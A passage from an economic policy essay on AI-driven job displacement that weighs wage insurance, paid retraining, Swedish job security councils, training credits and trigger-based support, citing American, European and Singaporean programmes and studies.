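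Briggs and Dong say that about 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence that the economy does not run out of jobs, but the figure covers more than 80 years and does not show how soon new jobs appear or whether displaced workers get them. After the China shock, new jobs went mostly to people who had not lost the old ones.

Demand can also grow when AI makes a service cheaper. If AI cuts the human time per translation by 60%, employment of translators stays the same if customers order two and a half times as many. Growth like that is plausible for product manuals, which firms often leave untranslated because of the cost. It is less plausible for tax preparation, since people don't have more returns to file when accountants charge less. Levy Yeyati cites French research in which firms that adopted AI increased employment on average, though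 the effect depended on how they used it.

Retirements are the most dependable way to absorb job losses. If 2.5% of workers retire each year, that more than covers the average losses of about 1.9% a year on Levy Yeyati's slow path, but only about two-fifths of the 6.4% a year on his fast one. Swedish workers in slowly declining occupations lost relatively little, partly because of retirements. But when an occupation shrinks through retirement, employers hire fewer beginners, so young people bear more of the harm. The American payroll data already show signs of this.

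On present evidence, the argument that disruption will be gradual is stronger for the next year or two than for the next ten. It fits the small number of job losses so far, but it depends on firms continuing to change slowly while the technology available to them improves faster.

### If AI learns the new jobs too

After earlier waves of automation, workers could move to tasks that machines could not do. A typist could become a receptionist because no machine could greet visitors. If AI learns new tasks about as quickly as people do, some workers will have to move again soon after retraining.

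Displaced workers would take much longer to find lasting jobs if AI later took some of their new jobs too. In the earlier example, six million workers lose their jobs over three years and find new ones at a rate of one million a year. If AI later takes half of all the jobs they move into, each worker will need two new jobs on average before finding one that lasts. Together they will need 12 million jobs instead of six million, which will take about 12 years to fill instead of six.

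It would also undermine the more hopeful models' shared assumption that displaced workers can move into jobs that are safe from AI. In Levy Yeyati's model, the jobs people move into are separate from the ones AI takes over. If they weren't, more people would have reason to stop looking for work. In the layoff model, workers who keep losing jobs regain less of their income. That brings the outcome closer to the top row of the table, where firms automate more than three times as many jobs as would be best for them.

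Young people would also have less reason to retrain. In Adão and colleagues' model, they learn scarce skills because they expect many years of higher pay. In the earlier retraining example, graduates of the two-year course need ten years of higher pay to make up for $80,000 in lost earnings. If AI acquires the same skills five years after they graduate, they recover only half of that.

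## What does the evidence imply for transition policy?

Displaced workers struggle for different reasons, and a policy helps only the workers whose obstacle it removes. A clerk whose best offer pays 20% less than her old job has a different problem from one who wants to become a nurse but can't go two years without a wage. Wage insurance looks promising for older workers who can find only lower-paid jobs, although the United States closed its scheme to newly laid-off workers in 2022. Training credits mostly pay course fees, which seldom stop people from retraining.

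| Policy | Obstacle it removes | Rough cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Required meeting with a counsellor | Searching too little or in the wrong place | $290 |
| Wage insurance | Available jobs pay less than the old one | $5,600 |
| Training designed with employers | No way into a better-paid industry | $4,500 to $23,000 |
| Long training with income support | Nothing to live on while studying | $27,000 |

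The costs come from American programmes in different years, so they are only a rough guide. None of these measures adds many jobs, so all of them would help less if AI leaves more people looking for work than employers want to hire.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the gap between their old pay and lower pay in a new job. The US scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for people who lost jobs to imports. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied the version that began in 2009. Workers aged 50 or over could choose it instead of the retraining that the main programme required. The insurance paid half the gap for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, if the new job paid no more than $50,000.

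Newly laid-off workers can no longer get Trade Adjustment Assistance, which lapsed in 2022 because Congress did not renew it, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). The program now serves only workers whom officials had already approved, and the Trump administration has proposed ending it altogether.

Suppose a worker's pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000. The scheme pays $5,000 a year for two years, so the worker's income is $45,000 in those years and $40,000 afterward. If the worker's pay stays at $40,000, the loss over ten years is $100,000, and the scheme replaces a tenth of it.

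The payments matter more for how they change people's behavior. Someone who would refuse any job under $44,000 might accept one at $38,000, because a payment of half the $12,000 gap in pay would bring their income to $44,000. The payments also make finding work quickly more valuable, which gives people a reason to search harder.

Hyman and colleagues compared workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with workers who were slightly too young for the scheme. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference had disappeared after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned at least $18,000 more, not counting the payments themselves, which is about a quarter more than the $68,630 average for workers just under the age limit.

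The gain came mainly from eligible workers spending about four months less out of work. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that these workers ended up in worse jobs, which had been the main fear about the policy. They also found no sign of better jobs or more moves into growing industries, which supporters had hoped for. The government gained more from higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits than it spent on the payments.

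The $18,000 figure depends heavily on a correction for disability benefits, whose rules also loosen at 50. The looser rules lead some people to stop working, so a simple comparison would understate what wage insurance achieved. Hyman and colleagues subtracted the difference at age 50 among workers whose applications to the trade programme had failed. A chart in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary of the study, shows that difference as about −$14,000 after four years. Without the correction, the gain would be closer to $4,000. The correction is reasonable, since the two groups of workers looked alike and responded similarly at 55, when the disability rules loosen again. Still, the evidence is stronger that wage insurance helped than that the gain was as large as $18,000.

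Schemes in Canada and Germany had weaker results, perhaps because of their rules. Canada's scheme covered 75% of the gap but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks. In the American scheme, over 40% of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than that. Germany's scheme required people to apply before they started the new job, and few did.

A national scheme for everyone might also work less well than a small one. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for the American scheme, and employers didn't know which applicants had it. If every displaced worker had it, an employer could offer lower pay and expect the government to make up half the difference. Participants could also be taking jobs that other people would have got. The effects were similar in places with high and low unemployment, which is encouraging, but the study had too few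 participants to measure this crowding out.

The old limits on wage insurance would exclude many of the people most exposed to AI. An analyst whose salary drops from $80,000 to $60,000 would get nothing, because the new job pays over $50,000. One whose salary drops to $48,000 would be entitled to $16,000 a year and would reach the $10,000 maximum in seven and a half months. Higher limits would cost more, and nobody has tested whether the program would still pay for itself. Graduates who can't get a first job have no old wage to insure, so wage insurance does nothing for the group that AI seems to have affected most so far.

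For older workers, though, wage insurance may be a good substitute for training. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that wage insurance and the trade programme's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

### Paying people while they study

Some workers can't find any reasonable job with the skills they have and may need years of study. The injured Danish workers who completed degrees had an income while they studied. Trade Adjustment Assistance similarly offered free training and extended unemployment payments for up to three years. Between 2009 and 2022 it spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 people, or about $27,000 each.

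Giving each displaced worker $27,000 of support is affordable while job losses are small. Goldman Sachs's estimate of 16,000 jobs lost to AI a month comes to about 190,000 a year. Supporting that many people would cost roughly $5 billion, rising to $54 billion if two million workers were displaced each year.

Sweden has made this kind of support part of its ordinary system. Since 2022, adults with a long work history have been able to study for up to 44 weeks on as much as 80% of their pay, up to a ceiling. They don't have to lose their jobs first, so a bookkeeper who sees her occupation shrinking can start early.

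The risk is that the state pays people to spend years on courses that don't help them. Long retraining in Denmark mainly helped people who would otherwise have been out of work for years. In a 2011 proposal published by the Hamilton Project, Jacobson and colleagues suggested reducing this risk with advice. Staff at job centres would check each person's choice of course before releasing a large grant, then keep meeting the student until the course ended. That seems sensible, but the grants would cover only training costs, such as tuition and books, and a 45-year-old with a mortgage also needs help with living costs.

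A government could also restrict long support to people who have searched for six months without success. This would exclude most of those who don't need it, but those who do would have to wait six months for it. Probably no rule can avoid both unnecessary support and delay, and a counsellor's judgment may do better than a fixed waiting period.

### Help before the last day at work

In Sweden, employers and unions jointly run job security councils, which help workers who are being laid off. Employers fund the councils through collective agreements, typically at about 0.3% of payroll, or $150 a year for a worker earning $50,000. Workers can see an adviser as soon as they receive notice. They can start looking for work while they still have a wage, and the adviser can contact other employers before the worker has a gap on their CV.

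Most displaced Swedes find work within a year, but that doesn't show how much the councils contribute. Many would have found jobs anyway, and Sweden has other generous programmes. The councils also haven't eliminated the lasting loss of earnings after mass layoffs. Their main advantage is timing, and American trials of job-search help suggest that good timing helps even when the support is brief.

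American unions would find it hard to copy them. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining in the United States, partly so that more workers have contact with a union. But just under 6% of private-sector workers belong to one, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), and workers in jobs exposed to AI are especially unlikely to be members. Unions would have to build the service in the industries where they are weakest. An American version could start sooner if states sent job-centre staff into firms that had announced layoffs.

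### Training credits and individual choice

Singapore's SkillsFuture programme relies on individuals to choose their own training. Since 2016, it has given citizens aged 25 and over a credit, at first S$500 (under US$400), to spend on approved courses. About 260,000 people used it in 2024, or roughly one in ten of those eligible. Take-up figures do not show whether the courses raised anyone's pay.

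The government has since moved away from small credits with few conditions, adding the guidance and help with living costs that the original credit lacked. In 2024 it gave citizens aged 40 and over another S$4,000, which they can spend only on a shorter list of courses chosen for their job prospects. In 2025 it began paying mid-career students half their previous earnings, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years of full-time study.

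Since July 2026, low-income students in the United States have been able to use a version of the Pell grant, called Workforce Pell, for job-related courses lasting 8 to 14 weeks. States have to approve each course, and at least 70% of its students must finish and at least 70% must find work. It is far too early to know how the courses affect earnings.

The 70% rules should exclude some very bad courses, but meeting the job target doesn't show that a course is good, because a college could do so by admitting people who would have found work anyway. The length of the courses is a bigger concern, because short courses under WIA did little for displaced workers, and the successful sectoral programmes offered much more than a course. Pell grants are also normally based on income from two years earlier, so someone laid off from a well-paid job may get little or nothing unless the college adjusts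 the figure.

Suppose a clerk earning $40,000 receives a $4,000 credit, which pays the full fees for a six-month course. If she stops working to study, she loses $20,000 in wages, so the credit covers only a sixth of the total cost. In the OECD's survey, adults who wanted training but couldn't take it cited a lack of time far more often than cost. The clerk would also still need to find out which course leads to a job, and whether any employer within driving distance is hiring.

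Training credits suit people who have some spare time and already know what they want to learn, such as an accountant who needs a certificate in new software. In *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy*, Orrell (2025) supports both larger training accounts and better forecasting of the skills local employers will need. Better forecasts would help, but forecasts are least reliable when AI is changing quickly.

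Training tied to employers deals with more of the clerk's problems, and an apprenticeship also pays her. But employers offer training places only when they need people. In a slump, or after AI has reduced their need for beginners, they offer fewer, just when more workers want them. A public subsidy can persuade some firms to keep training, but it will also pay others for apprentices they would have taken on anyway.

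### Should workers have to prove that AI took their jobs?

Several recent plans propose help specifically for people displaced by AI. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes federal wage insurance for workers over a certain age who have to take lower-paid jobs "due to AI disruption", with technology owners and investors paying for it. It seems fair to ask the people who profit from AI to compensate those who lose by it, but somebody would have to decide which layoffs AI caused.

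Trade Adjustment Assistance had the same problem with imports. According to Equitable Growth, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the programme's first six years. They approved 81% in 1980, then under 15% in 1981 and 1982, after the Reagan administration took a harder line. Workers were no less affected by imports, but because eligibility depended on officials' judgment, the government could shrink the programme without repealing it.

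AI would be even harder than imports to identify as the cause of a layoff. Rising imports are some evidence of why a factory closed, but a firm that cuts 50 office jobs may have bought AI software, lost a client and hired too many people in 2021. Some employers already blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. Offering better benefits to workers laid off because of AI would lead more employers to blame it, while taxing employers for those layoffs would discourage them from doing so.

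The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the case for strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance. A major advantage of this approach is that a laid-off claims clerk gets help whether her employer replaced her with software or went bankrupt. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* objects that the system was designed to replace income for a short time, not to move workers out of a shrinking industry. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that many freelancers neither pay into unemployment insurance nor can expect benefits from it. Many translators and illustrators are freelancers.

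These gaps are good reasons to extend the ordinary system, but not to make workers prove that AI caused their job loss. Wage insurance and longer support for study can be open to anyone who has lost an established job and meets the same conditions.

Health insurance is another obstacle in the United States, where many people get it through their employer. Edwards (2026) considers it the main barrier to a proper programme for the long-term unemployed. Laid-off workers who keep their old employer's plan have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own, which can use up savings they would otherwise spend on a longer job search or a course. Cover that doesn't depend on a job would help people displaced for any reason, but it would require changing how American health care is financed, a much larger project than helping workers displaced by AI.

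### Equip workers, insure them, create jobs or slow down?

The disagreement over these measures is partly about what policy should try to achieve. Brookings groups the options into those that slow automation, steer employers and workers, reduce hardship, or make deeper changes such as a shorter working week or public ownership of AI wealth. It recommends some of each, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide what comes first, and people reasonably disagree about that.

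One argument for equipping workers with new skills is that the gains can last longer than insurance payments. When wage insurance ends after two years, the worker in the earlier example is back on $40,000, while someone who has completed a good technical course may keep earning more for a decade. The best sectoral programmes and the Danish degrees show that such gains are possible. But it is hard to choose skills that will still be valuable when the course ends, and fewer workers could benefit from training than need help.

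Insurance doesn't require anyone to predict which skills will last, because a payment is worth the same whether AI can do bookkeeping next year or only in 2035. The economist Robert Litan has promoted wage insurance for decades, and Brookings (2016) reports his argument that it gets people back to work quickly and is "targeted and inexpensive". He offers a costed plan for AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published in autumn 2026. However, insurance spreads a loss without undoing it, and becomes expensive if millions of people claim at once.

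Neither approach helps much if there aren't enough jobs, which is the best argument for policies that raise demand for labour. Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, starting by expanding AmeriCorps, the national service programme. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue in a 2026 Brookings paper that firms and developers invest too little in AI that makes workers' skills more valuable. They consider nine ways to change this, including tax reform and investment in health care and education.

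EPI (2026), a think tank close to the labour movement, goes further and blames inequality and unemployment more on employers' power than on technology. It recommends making unions easier to form and keeping unemployment low. Low unemployment would help almost every worker discussed so far, because workers lose less when employers compete for staff. Steering AI is harder to get right, because AI that increases employment in accounting could still lower the pay of older and highly paid accountants.

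The case for slowing automation is that the economy can absorb job losses more easily when they are spread over more years. Some economic models favour a temporary tax on automation. Some states have begun to limit particular uses of AI. According to Brookings, Illinois passed laws in 2025 that prohibit AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals, and New York legislators have proposed taxing firms that replace workers or withholding their subsidies.

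A tax on replacing workers with AI would be difficult to enforce. A firm could avoid it by not filling jobs when people leave, which is how most of the adjustment seems to be happening, and a new firm that never hired clerks would owe nothing. The tax would also slow adoption, delaying cheaper services and any jobs that come with them. AI-related job losses are still small, so an economy-wide tax is hard to justify, though that could change if losses accelerated.

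### What to start now and what to hold ready

Researchers still disagree about how much AI has affected employment. Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from November 2026, argues that this uncertainty does not excuse failing to help workers today. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, from August, predicts uneven effects and argues for targeted, adaptive policy over sweeping intervention. A government can follow both pieces of advice by starting with measures that cost little if AI causes little disruption.

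Wage insurance makes sense even if AI displaces few workers, because it pays only when people lose their jobs and take a pay cut. Counselling soon after a layoff has already been worth its cost in several states. Publishing what past students earned after each training course costs little and would be useful in any economy. Lipson argues in a piece covered by Work Shift that if the shock proves limited, governments will have "spent modestly on reforms worth making anyway".

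Policymakers also need better data. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (Manning, 2025) recommends surveying firms about AI every two weeks and publishing quarterly figures on which occupations people move between. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require employers to disclose layoffs related to AI. Those disclosures would depend on employers' own accounts of why they cut jobs, so the figures on moves between occupations would probably be more reliable.

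Years of income support for large numbers of people, public jobs and broad limits on automation are too expensive to start on the basis of a forecast. Manning suggests an assistance programme for workers in high-risk occupations, which could expand if data on automation and job changes showed a need. Congress could write the conditions for expanding it into law in advance. For example, longer support for study might begin once layoffs in highly exposed occupations had been at least 50% above their five-year average for six months, and end when they fell to within 20% of that average. These thresholds are only illustrative. A fixed rule would prevent officials from cutting off help when claims rose, as they did with Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1981.

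The unemployment rate alone would be a poor trigger for transition support because it misses people who have stopped looking for work and graduates who have settled for a job in a shop. A rule based on layoffs would also miss those graduates, so it needs a second condition, such as a sharp fall in hiring of people under 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Neither condition requires proof that AI was the cause.

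Support needs to be available quickly because job losses may come suddenly. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. If Congress waited until a recession to design a programme, many workers would run out of savings before it opened. Payments can start within weeks of a trigger if the rules and payment systems already exist. Training places take longer to add because courses such as nursing need teachers and hospital placements. Colleges would therefore need to add some places before the trigger, in occupations that are already short of staff.
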